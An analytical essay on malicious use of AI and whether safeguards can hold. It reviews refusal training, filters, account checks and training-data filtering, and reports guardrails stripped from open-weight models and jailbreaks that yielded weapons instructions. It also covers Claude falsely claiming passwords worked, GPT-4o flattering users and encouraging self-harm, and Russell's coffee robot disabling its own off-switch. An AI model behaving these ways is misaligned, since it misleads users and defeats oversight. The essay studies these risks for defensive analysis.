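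This should reassure people who worry about weapons that have to work reliably, but it's less reassuring about plain destruction. LeCun remarked that it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet can fail. A saboteur needs only one of them and doesn't have to build the turbojet. Similarly, someone who alters an existing AI model starts from work its developer has already paid for.

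Another objection is that even if someone succeeds in building a malevolent AI, it will be no worse than a malevolent human, because the victim suffers the same harm from either. Yampolskiy replies that a more intelligent opponent can do far more damage, and that human defenders, who can often beat human attackers, may not be able to beat it. An AI is also likely to think differently from people and so to find ways of doing harm that nobody expected.

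His reply assumes a machine more capable than the people who oppose it. The objection is partly right about AI as criminals and spies have used it so far. Most of the crimes are old ones committed on a larger scale. A model that thinks differently from its operators can also fail in ways they did not expect, as when Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work. But the objection weakens as models improve, so it cannot support a general claim that AI is safe.

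Yampolskiy lists, but does not answer, the claim that malevolent use of AI is a human problem and not a computer problem. This claim does little to support sceptics who trust engineers to keep AI safe. Anyone who believes it has accepted that better computer engineering won't solve the problem, and is relying on the police instead.

### Will anyone stop them?

LeCun's answer to the problem of malicious builders is that other people will have AI too. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the Facebook post in which he first made this argument, half in jest. If somebody builds a malevolent general AI, LeCun wrote, others can build a narrow AI whose only purpose is to destroy it. With equal resources, the narrow AI should win because it can put everything into the fight, while the malevolent one must use some of its computing power to take over the world.

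By 2019 Yann LeCun was arguing in earnest that specialised AI systems could defend against harmful ones. The *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a Facebook discussion in which he said that specialised machines "always beat general ones". He compared the defending systems to police with jurisdiction over AI systems but not people. When TIME asked him in 2024 about a human who programs the urge to dominate into an AI, he replied, "it's my good AI against your bad AI."

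LeCun is partly right. Governments and large companies have far more computing power than any gang, and AI developers have already cut off many attackers. But his word "always" is too strong. A cheap chess program beats nearly everyone because the rules of chess are fixed and the program is built for that one game. An attacker can choose what to attack and how, and a specialised defender may be guarding something else.

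LeCun also said in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that a virus is "infinitely less intelligent than you, but it can still kill you". He meant that people could destroy even a superintelligent machine by attacking it physically. The same fact is a problem for his plan. If an AI helps somebody make a deadly pathogen, a defending AI with authority only over AI systems can destroy the first AI, but it cannot stop the pathogen from spreading.

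Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, argued in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that as tools become more powerful, individuals can do more damage and society has less time to respond. When individuals had less power, the damage from their mistakes or bad aims stayed limited and local. He also asked how anyone could guarantee that no single human would unleash a dangerous AI, perhaps out of greed for power. LeCun pointed to laws, which have long shaped the conduct of people, companies and governments, but admitted that they occasionally fail with companies and governments.

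When the neuroscientist Tony Zador suggested "protector robots", Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying" and joked that America's gun lobby would approve. Bengio took him to mean that the protectors would carry weapons and might go wrong. TIME's interviewer made a similar point to LeCun, saying that police and armies have a monopoly on force, but nobody would have one in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons although the police have most of the legal right to use force. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That may have been true, but it is an odd defence of the comparison. His case depends on defenders staying ahead of attackers, and in a country full of privately owned guns, attackers can be as well armed as the people they attack.

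LeCun has kept to his general view. According to the transcriber's account in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said at the UN's Open Source Week that fears about AI are overblown.

Pinker argues that norms and laws, rather than technology, explain almost all the differences in freedom of thought between times and places. European authorities burned heretics when people still wrote with quill pens. Rich democracies have long been able to put a government camera in every bedroom but have not done so, because their citizens would not tolerate it. He admits that one can imagine the worst tyrants having the best technology, but thinks that in the real world people should watch norms and laws rather than machines.

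This argument is strong for societies that have such norms but much weaker for others, and Pinker notes that many strongman states routinely jail or kill their critics. In Mali, the warrant requirement was taken out of the consultant's surveillance system. Pinker could fairly reply that Mali's institutions were at fault and that a government with better institutions would have kept the requirement. But a builder of harmful AI needs only one place with bad norms, and his victims may live elsewhere.

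The accident figures have a similar weakness as evidence about malice, because they come from a setting where engineers, regulators and companies mostly wanted fewer deaths and nobody was trying to cause more.

Laws can deter or imprison people who do not share the norms. In 2015 Yampolskiy thought a criminal law against malevolent AI was necessary, but by 2021 he doubted that it would be enough. These positions are compatible, since a law can be necessary but not sufficient. He says it would be unreasonable to rely on regulation because laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have performed so badly. But he judges those laws by whether the crimes continue, and by that test laws against murder have also failed. A fair test would compare the amount of hacking now with the amount there would be if it were legal, and he does not make that comparison.

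*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* poses two open research questions. It asks which processes could produce strong, enforceable norms for AI without entrenching biased ones, and which earlier technologies people managed to govern for everyone's benefit rather than treating them as a contest. Pinker writes as though history had largely answered both questions.

Norms, laws and defenders make the full Doomsday Computer very unlikely. No lone builder can make a machine "universally empowered", because other people hold most of the power and would have to hand it over. But a malicious system can do great damage with a small share of that power, and it need not be tamperproof if it does the damage before anyone tampers with it.

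### How much the sceptic has to give up

Malicious builders refute the view that engineering alone will make AI safe, because some risk would remain even if every well-meaning engineer did perfect work. People have already built harmful systems on purpose, and neither law nor the safeguards on other companies' models stopped all of them.

The argument from malice leaves open how large the remaining risk is. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that every doomsday scenario depends on a long series of conditions and fails if any one of them is not met. This objection is sensible for a single builder, who has to want the harm, manage to build the system and get past everyone who might stop him. Most people who try will fail at some step, but the argument from malice requires only one of them to succeed.

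The danger depends heavily on how many people try to build harmful AI. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent with ten attempts and about 63 per cent with a thousand. Yampolskiy estimates neither the number of attempts nor the chance that each succeeds, so a sceptic can accept everything he writes about malice and still think the danger small.

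The argument also doesn't establish whether well-meant systems will escape human control. Russell gives a separate reason for that fear, which doesn't depend on malicious builders. People give most AI systems a fixed objective, but they are bad at stating everything they care about. A capable machine will therefore pursue an objective that leaves something important out, and it may act in advance to prevent anyone from interfering. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he illustrates this with a simple mathematical model of a robot that earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best strategy for earning the reward includes pressing the button.

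LeCun compared such a robot to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave them out. Russell replied that Facebook, whose platform reaches billions of people, had once maximised clicks and later dropped that goal because it was the wrong one. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company saw the bad effects and corrected them. The example partly supports both of them, because a competent company deployed a faulty objective, which testing was supposed to prevent, but was also able to change it. They disagree about whether the correction would come in time if the system were far more powerful.

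The two objections address different parts of Pinker's argument. The existence of malicious builders refutes the premise that all the feared harms are blunders, while Russell doubts that competent engineers will catch the blunders. A person can accept either objection without the other. Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote in 2016 that he knew of nobody who was concerned about malevolent AI. He and his colleagues worried about the coffee robot. LeCun took nearly the opposite position in 2019, when he said that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". This concedes the possibility that most concerns Yampolskiy, so LeCun's confidence depends on the defenders as well as good engineering.

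So Yampolskiy goes too far when he says that malevolent AI makes the denial of AI risk "scientifically unsound". It does refute those he calls deniers, who reject all concern about AI, including concern about systems already in use. LeCun is not one of them, because he told TIME that AI would have some nefarious uses, as the printing press did, and that the benefits might make them worth living with. He is weighing harms against benefits, and an example of a malicious builder adds to the harms but does not show whether they outweigh the benefits.

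Yampolskiy also describes the "AI safety skeptic", who accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks that safe AI is impossible, in theory or at least in practice. Despite the similar name, this view is very different from that of an AI risk sceptic, who expects things to go well. Yampolskiy has some sympathy with the AI safety sceptic, and compares proving that an AI will behave in new surroundings to proving that a pit bull is safe with everyone. But he regards it as an open question whether anyone can solve the problem of controlling AI, and he thinks people should try.

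Malicious builders don't help the AI safety sceptic's case much. They show that we can't count on every builder to use a safe design, but a safe design could still exist. If Russell's deferential machines worked perfectly, the sceptic would be wrong, even though a malicious builder could still build something else.

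## Can safeguards hold against someone who wants to remove them?

Claude's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni rocket engineers' requests, but the engineers still got some help. How well a safeguard works depends on who is trying to get past it. A casual user gives up if the model refuses. A skilled individual keeps trying, but can reach the model only through the developer's service. A holder of the weights has downloaded or stolen the model and runs it privately. An insider works for the developer.

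| Safeguard | Casual user | Skilled individual | Holder of the weights | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Usually stops them | Often fails after repeated attempts | Fails, sometimes within minutes | Fails if they can retrain the model |
| Filtering requests and answers | Usually stops them | Stops many attempts but not all | Absent | Depends on who can switch the filters off |
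| Checking and watching accounts | Deters or bans them | Slows them until they find another account | Absent | Covers customers, not staff |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Stops them unless they supply the material | Stops them unless they supply the material | Delays them while they retrain the model | Weak if they can reach an unfiltered version |

The column on insiders is inferred from the access staff are likely to have, while the other columns are based mainly on tests and recorded cases.

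### Training a model to refuse

AI companies employ many people to teach their models when and how to refuse. Refusals deter most casual users, but WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that some harmful requests get through and that users complain when models refuse innocent ones.

Skilled individuals get much further. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, tested Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Within a week, and without retraining the model, Mindgard had obtained bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons.

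Someone who holds a model's weights can alter the model instead of persuading it to comply. Refusal training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, so a small alteration can undo the training. In May 2026, Financial Times journalists removed the protections from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the newspaper's article as reprinted in The Irish Times. The altered model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused. In tests that the Financial Times ran with Alice, an AI safety company, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. These tests measured whether the models would answer, and the answers could still be wrong.

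Google replied that all open models have this problem and that it evaluates its own before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not release models it thinks pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta claimed that the refusals will last. Both companies are relying largely on their judgment that a released model will not be too dangerous.

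One newspaper's success might only mean that it picked a weak model, so Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost much of its ability is of little use to a criminal. On every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74.

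Other researchers had hardened five of those models against such attacks. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. One hardened model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version.

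Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, though brief trials on two larger ones gave similar results. Some defences did better against a much weaker attack. With careful tuning, one of them cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07, so hardening may stop a weak attempt. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found a similar gap in earlier research. People who invent a defence often report that it survives thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones survive several hundred steps.

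Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that somebody else has already altered. Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, listed about 600 such models in 2024 and over 6,000 when WXXI News reported on them in 2026. CBS News later found more than 8,000. The developer of one program that removes refusals told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads between them.

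The Hugging Face figures cover models altered by one popular method, so the full number is higher. They probably also include many near-copies, and a download doesn't show how anyone used the model. Police can use such models to simulate terrorist attacks, and security researchers use them to study criminals. But the figures mean that a casual user can download model weights with the refusals already removed.

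### Filters and account checks

Filters are separate from the model, so a person who talks the model out of refusing may still not get the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) think that filters can greatly reduce the success of such attacks but are unlikely to stop them all. Filters also have trouble with requests that look ordinary individually, like the conversations on the fraudulent dating apps.

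Developers can't solve this just by making filters stricter, because strict filters also obstruct defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News reports that the models' safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

A company that watches an account over weeks can connect requests that seem harmless separately, and then ban the user. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can also update, restrict or withdraw it. These measures work best against people who need the model for a long project, and less well against people who buy access through resellers or use false names. A ban can also come too late, as it did for the surveillance platform in Mali.

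Neither safeguard holds once someone has downloaded a model's weights, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this second problem with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Developers' inability to withdraw open-weight models is one reason the release of weights is so contested.

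An employee who maintains the filters may be able to switch them off, and checks on customers do not cover staff. A company probably has to depend on ordinary security against insiders, such as making sure that no one person can alter a model without someone else's involvement.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model that never learned how to do something dangerous can't explain how to do it, even if it doesn't refuse. An attacker who has the weights would have to train it on the subject, which should take longer than removing a refusal.

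O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on a full collection of text and others on the same collection with documents related to biological threats removed. To filter the text, they used a list of keywords and, in one version, a small classifier that reviewed part of what the list had caught. The stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about biological threats, and no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

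They then retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with defences added after training.

That is a large improvement over other defences, but the computing was still cheap. The retraining took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and Casper and colleagues think an attack of this kind might cost only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be a greater obstacle than the computing. They used an existing set of 24,453 documents, whose creators reported spending over $200,000 on it, similar sets and the accompanying tests. Truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. This difficulty would hold back a novice more than a trained biologist or a state, although someone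 with the expertise to choose the right documents also needs the model less.

O'Brien and colleagues describe several limits. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied along with the question. A second defence, added after training, helped with this, but nothing they tried withstood supplied documents and retraining together. They note that a person who can already find the right document may gain little from having a model read it. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. Their models were small, had no training as chatbots, and answered multiple-choice questions on a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and a better attack than theirs might have succeeded.

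Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised another objection in the Financial Times article. He argued that a model trained without material on dangerous subjects may be too naive to recognize malicious use. If he is right, filtering could weaken refusals in areas it does not fully cover.

Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data, whereas earlier researchers had removed whole documents. They found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and that it resisted hostile retraining ten times better than a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

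*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text an attacker had to train a filtered model on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model, with about a billion weights, needed roughly 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. When Glarou and Jaggi interrupted the original training at intervals to push the model away from predicting medical documents, the attacker needed 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many. The same technique only tripled the amount in the smallest model, so it may work even better in models larger than those tested.

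The figures of 100,000 and 300 million tokens don't contradict each other, because the two teams measured different things. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict their text well, long before it can answer hard questions about them. A developer who claims that filtering holds for some number of tokens therefore has to say which ability the attacker was trying to restore.

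How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues report that filtering an entire scientific field seems to give durable protection, while filtering a niche topic does not. One attempt at filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, which OpenAI had maliciously retrained as a test before release. Hacking is particularly awkward to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

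Some biology models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, and their developers have relied heavily on filtering the training data. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may still be able to recover the abilities that filtering was meant to prevent by fine-tuning the model.

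*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which developers concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights and remove that part before release. They can keep a complete version for trusted users. That version is useful to legitimate scientists, but a thief or an insider could steal it.

### The conflict between obedience and misuse

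The safeguards described so far are meant to make a model refuse or fail. Much of AI safety research aims for the opposite, an "aligned" model that reliably does what people want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse* that achieving this could increase the danger from malicious people. A very powerful AI with its own goals might take control away from humanity. If it faithfully served its operators instead, they could use it to dominate everyone else.

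Friederich gives the simplest argument that alignment conflicts with preventing misuse, which is that a completely aligned AI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose wishes the AI follows, since it could instead give weight to everyone whose interests count morally. They conclude that the conflict is not true by definition, but they still expect it in practice because a person who can retrain the AI can change whom it serves.

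Developers commonly train models on ratings of their answers to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a malicious user, and harmlessness is supposed to offset this. Training that stopped Claude's false claims about passwords would have helped the GTG-1002 spies as well as honest users. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, tampering removed the refusals and left most of the general ability intact, so the attacker still benefits from the developer's work to make the model helpful.

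"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method in which a model rates answers according to written principles, acknowledges that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". An AI designed to accept correction has a similar drawback, since someone who steals it can "correct" it too. Russell's deferential machines would share this problem if they deferred to whoever was operating them.

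The conflict matters less for someone who only wants destruction, because they have little need for a reliable system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that even a partly aligned system might be enough for a single catastrophic act.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also look for ways to reduce the risk of an AI takeover without helping malicious users. An AI might act on learned habits without planning ahead, or it might have only limited goals, such as having fun tonight rather than maximising pleasure forever. Either design could give it less reason to seek power. But breaking into one company by Friday is also a limited goal, so limiting an AI's goals would not hinder a criminal much. An AI that couldn't plan would be bad at carrying out a break-in, but it would also be a poor assistant, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect capable systems to plan.

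Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness, a model's ability to keep behaving the same way when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs. A perfectly robust model would refuse a harmful request however the user phrased it. They see no direct path from robustness research to misuse. That seems right for people who use a model through a developer's service, but it is less convincing for people who have the weights, because nobody has yet shown that refusals can survive determined retraining. A malicious builder could also apply the research to his own system, so that nobody else's prompts could divert it from its task.

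A very capable AI with the goal of resisting misuse might prevent most of it. But it would have to disobey people to do so, and its developers might then struggle to correct a mistake in its goals. Leaving dangerous material out of training avoids this problem, since even an obedient model can't provide knowledge it doesn't have. However, GTG-1002 relied on a model's programming ability and persistence, which ordinary customers pay for, so developers are unlikely to filter them out.

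Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung particularly emphasise governance. They suggest independent risk assessments before deployment, clearer legal liability and checks on customers' identities, and they argue that these can reduce the risks of takeover and misuse together. Their argument is plausible for companies that answer to a regulator, but they also recognise that a malevolent government might force designers to build what it wants. The same government would be in charge of enforcing the rules.

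## How can a risk assessment count an adversary who chooses?

An engineer who wants to know how often a pump will fail can count the failures of similar pumps. If 3 in 1,000 broke down last year, about 3 in 1,000 will probably break down next year, because pumps don't respond to the engineer's predictions. Probabilistic risk assessment, which grew out of the study of nuclear reactor accidents, extends this idea to whole systems. Analysts work out which chains of failures could end in disaster, estimate the probability of each link, and multiply those probabilities together.

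Past rates are a much worse guide to people who do harm on purpose. Suppose nine of a building's ten doors are locked. Someone who tries one door at random gets in one time in ten, so the locks cut the risk by 90 per cent. A burglar who tries every door always gets in, and the locks only delay him by a few minutes. The developer did the same when he sent his requests to a more permissive model whenever Claude was likely to refuse, so Claude's refusal rate would greatly overstate how much the refusals hindered him.

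### The dispute over terrorism risk

Whether the engineers' method works for attackers became a practical question after 11 September 2001. The US government formed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the national laboratories proposed that it use probabilistic risk assessment to compare threats. DHS produced a bioterrorism assessment in 2006 and commissioned a review of it. The review, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support. It also questioned how DHS had modelled terrorists' behaviour. DHS promised that later editions of the assessment would incorporate every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable".

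Analysts can correct their arithmetic. It is harder to settle whether they can sensibly put a probability on a terrorist's choice. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the practice in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). All probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, they argued, and in this respect an attack is no different from an earthquake or a burst pipe. They advocated a standard formula:

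risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences if it does

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject the comparison with earthquakes, partly because the attacker may read the assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, then carries out the one in the middle. The attack that the experts ranked first then has no chance of happening. Another attacker might trust the experts and attempt whatever they say is most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The formula doesn't distinguish between these two attackers.

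Keeping the assessment secret would not solve the problem, because an attacker can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B 60 per cent, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can concentrate on B and cut the deaths from B to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from either attack to 200,000.

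B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so a conventional analysis recommends defending B. That is right if the attacker knows no more than the defender. But he may be able to find out in advance whether B would work. If he learns that it would fail, he switches to A, which nobody has defended. Brown and Cox's assumptions give these expected deaths:

| Defence | Attacker can find out nothing more | Attacker can find out whether B would work | Attacker can find out whether each would work |
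|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last column, the attacker chooses A when both would work.)

A defender who doesn't know which column applies can't calculate a single correct probability for each attack. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, an approach called robust optimisation. In this example, that defence is the split. It leads to 60,000 more deaths on average if the attacker is ignorant, but saves as many as 198,000 lives if he is well informed.

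They also suggest that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, because an attacker who can research both options will sometimes discover that neither would work and decide not to attack. But in their own example, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 per cent when the attacker can find out nothing to 72 per cent when he can research both options. The better-informed attacker gives up only the attempts that would have failed. A malicious person who could use an AI model to find out reliably which of his plans would fail would be more dangerous, even if the model made no single plan easier to carry out.

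Past success rates can mislead even when they are accurate. In another invented example, the defender knows only the bottom row of this table:

| Attackers | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks succeed about twice as often as type A attacks for both groups. Type A appears to be the greater danger only because the elite attackers have nearly always chosen it. If the defender therefore strengthens the defences against type A, the elite attackers switch to type B and more attacks succeed.

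Statistics about AI misuse can mislead in the same way. Few of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude to move through a network after breaking in. Claude may have been little help with this, or the people who could have used it well may have had easier ways to get what they wanted. Anthropic would need to know which explanation is right before it could predict what attackers would do after it blocked the more common kinds of misuse.

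Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations that he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that he had not refuted any of their examples. They think that one compromise, asking intelligence analysts to consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probabilities, may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows something the analysts don't. For example, a defender who sees only the bottom row of the table cannot work out the two rows above from it.

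Brown and Cox are right that attackers differ from earthquakes in a way that can ruin a calculation. Because their numbers are invented, they prove that the formula can go badly wrong but don't show how often. They want analysts to model what an attacker might learn and how he would respond, instead of putting a single number on his behaviour as the formula does.

### Starting from a specified attacker

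The nuclear industry, where probabilistic assessment began, uses a different approach to protect its plants from attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives operators a description, called the design basis threat, of the attackers they must be able to defeat. The public version describes well-trained and dedicated attackers who may have help from an insider. Details such as the number of attackers are secret. Teams playing the attackers regularly test the guards in mock assaults.

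This approach tests whether the defence would hold instead of estimating how likely an attack is. Assessors don't have to guess what terrorists currently want, and the attackers in the exercise can choose the weakest point. The approach suits rare disasters, which have too few past cases to estimate a rate.

The weakness of a design basis threat is that somebody has to choose the attacker. If the specified attacker is too weak, a plant can pass every exercise and still be vulnerable, and if the attacker is too strong, nobody can afford the defences. The US Government Accountability Office criticised the Commission in 2006 because its staff had removed or reduced some of the specified weapons after hearing from the industry, which gave the impression that the cost of defence had shaped the threat. The Commission also left out deliberate crashes of large aircraft, which it considered the job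 of other parts of the government. A design basis threat therefore includes a judgment about which attackers the operator is responsible for stopping.

An AI company could specify attackers in a similar way. It might require its filters to withstand a skilled person with several accounts for a month, and its computer security to stop a criminal gang, but not necessarily a major state, from stealing the model's weights. A tester could check both. The requirement would also make public which attackers the company did not expect to stop, which an average refusal rate does not show. It would not give the total risk, because that depends on how many attackers of each kind there are.

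### A simple model of many attackers

A short formula shows how the number of attackers matters. Let N be the number of people willing to attempt some catastrophic act, and let s be the chance that any one of them succeeds in a given year. Each person fails with probability 1 − s. If the attempts are independent, the chance that everyone fails is (1 − s) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance P that at least one succeeds is:

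P = 1 − (1 − s)^N

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 willing people, P is about 1 per cent a year. If the release of a new AI model gives another 9,000 willing people the same chance, N becomes 10,000 and P rises to about 9.5 per cent. When P is small, it is roughly N times s, so doubling the number of attackers raises P by nearly as much as doubling each attacker's chance of success.

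Withholding the model may not bring the risk back to 1 per cent. If 70 per cent of the additional people would get the capability from somewhere else, 6,300 of them remain dangerous, so N is 7,300 and P is about 7.0 per cent. Withholding the model then reduces the risk by 2.5 percentage points, rather than the 8.5 points that the release seemed to add.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but with AI they often aren't, because everyone who uses a model benefits from the same abilities and has to get past the same safeguards. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the model is no help at all, and a 1 per cent chance that it has an unnoticed ability that gives each of the 10,000 people a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The average chance per person is still 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of successful attacks is still one every ten years. But P falls from 9.5 per cent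 to about 1 per cent, and if the ability does exist, about ten attacks succeed in a year. A country that could cope with one attack might not cope with ten in a year, so an assessment based only on P would miss the worse danger.

The assumption of a fixed s also fails, because attackers differ in skill. If the 9,000 newcomers are novices with a tenth of the original group's chance, the release raises P only to about 1.9 per cent. Most of the danger would then come from the skilled 1,000, and a small improvement in their chances could matter more than thousands of new novices. s also changes over time, because attackers learn from their failures, as Aum Shinrikyo did, and the police and AI companies learn from attacks. N may also rise after a well-publicised success.

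Despite these faults, the formula is useful because it requires anyone who claims that a release is dangerous, or safe, to say how many people would use the model for harm and how much it would help them.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The 2.5 percentage points in the example are the marginal risk of the release, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues focused on marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed that anyone assessing an open-weight model should identify a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and which defences exist, and only then look for evidence of what the model adds and consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. They found that much of the earlier research on misuse had not made this comparison. For example, a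 study might show that a model would explain something dangerous without checking whether a search engine would too.

The comparison is fair to a developer, who should not be blamed for dangers that exist anyway. But the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a regulator permits any model that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. Ten models in succession can each pass this test and together raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level, an increase that nobody approved.

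Competition makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, the 6,300 people who would get the capability anyway might all get it from a single rival's model. The developer can truthfully say that holding back alone would lower the risk only from 9.5 to 7.0 per cent. If the rival held back too, the risk would fall to 1 per cent. Assessing one release at a time doesn't attribute that further 6-percentage-point reduction to either developer.

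Measuring every release against a fixed date would prevent the creeping increase, but it could also block a new model that adds no risk beyond that of the open-weight models people have already downloaded. Blocking it would not make anyone safer, because nobody can recall those earlier models. The current baseline is therefore the right one for a developer deciding about a single model, while a government that wants to know how much risk the whole industry has created needs a fixed one.

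*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI used both kinds of comparison to test gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. Before the release, OpenAI researchers acted as a skilled attacker with a large computing budget. They retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared its test results with those of other models.

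The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Comparing it with o3 sets a fixed limit, which does not rise when a competitor releases a new model. OpenAI also compared the retrained model with existing open-weight models and concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what such models could do in biology but did not substantially advance them. The results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

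The study is a good example of testing against a specified attacker, and it is more informative than a refusal rate because it assumes that the refusals are gone. Its main limit is that attackers keep the weights and can later apply training methods that nobody had invented in August 2025. OpenAI also chose the ceiling, played the attacker and wanted to release the model, a combination familiar to critics of the nuclear industry. Once gpt-oss was available, it became part of the baseline for the next developer.

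### Estimates of real risks

Forecasts can replace the invented numbers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, about how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this risk at 0.3 per cent a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4 per cent with safeguards, including compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and protections on closed AI models.

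On these estimates, safeguards would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI added. That is encouraging, but it depends on the experts' guess about how attackers would respond to the safeguards, which is the kind of guess Brown and Cox distrust. Most respondents also expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, whereas tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in 2025. They could still be right about terrorists, but this error is a reason not to treat their estimates as precise.

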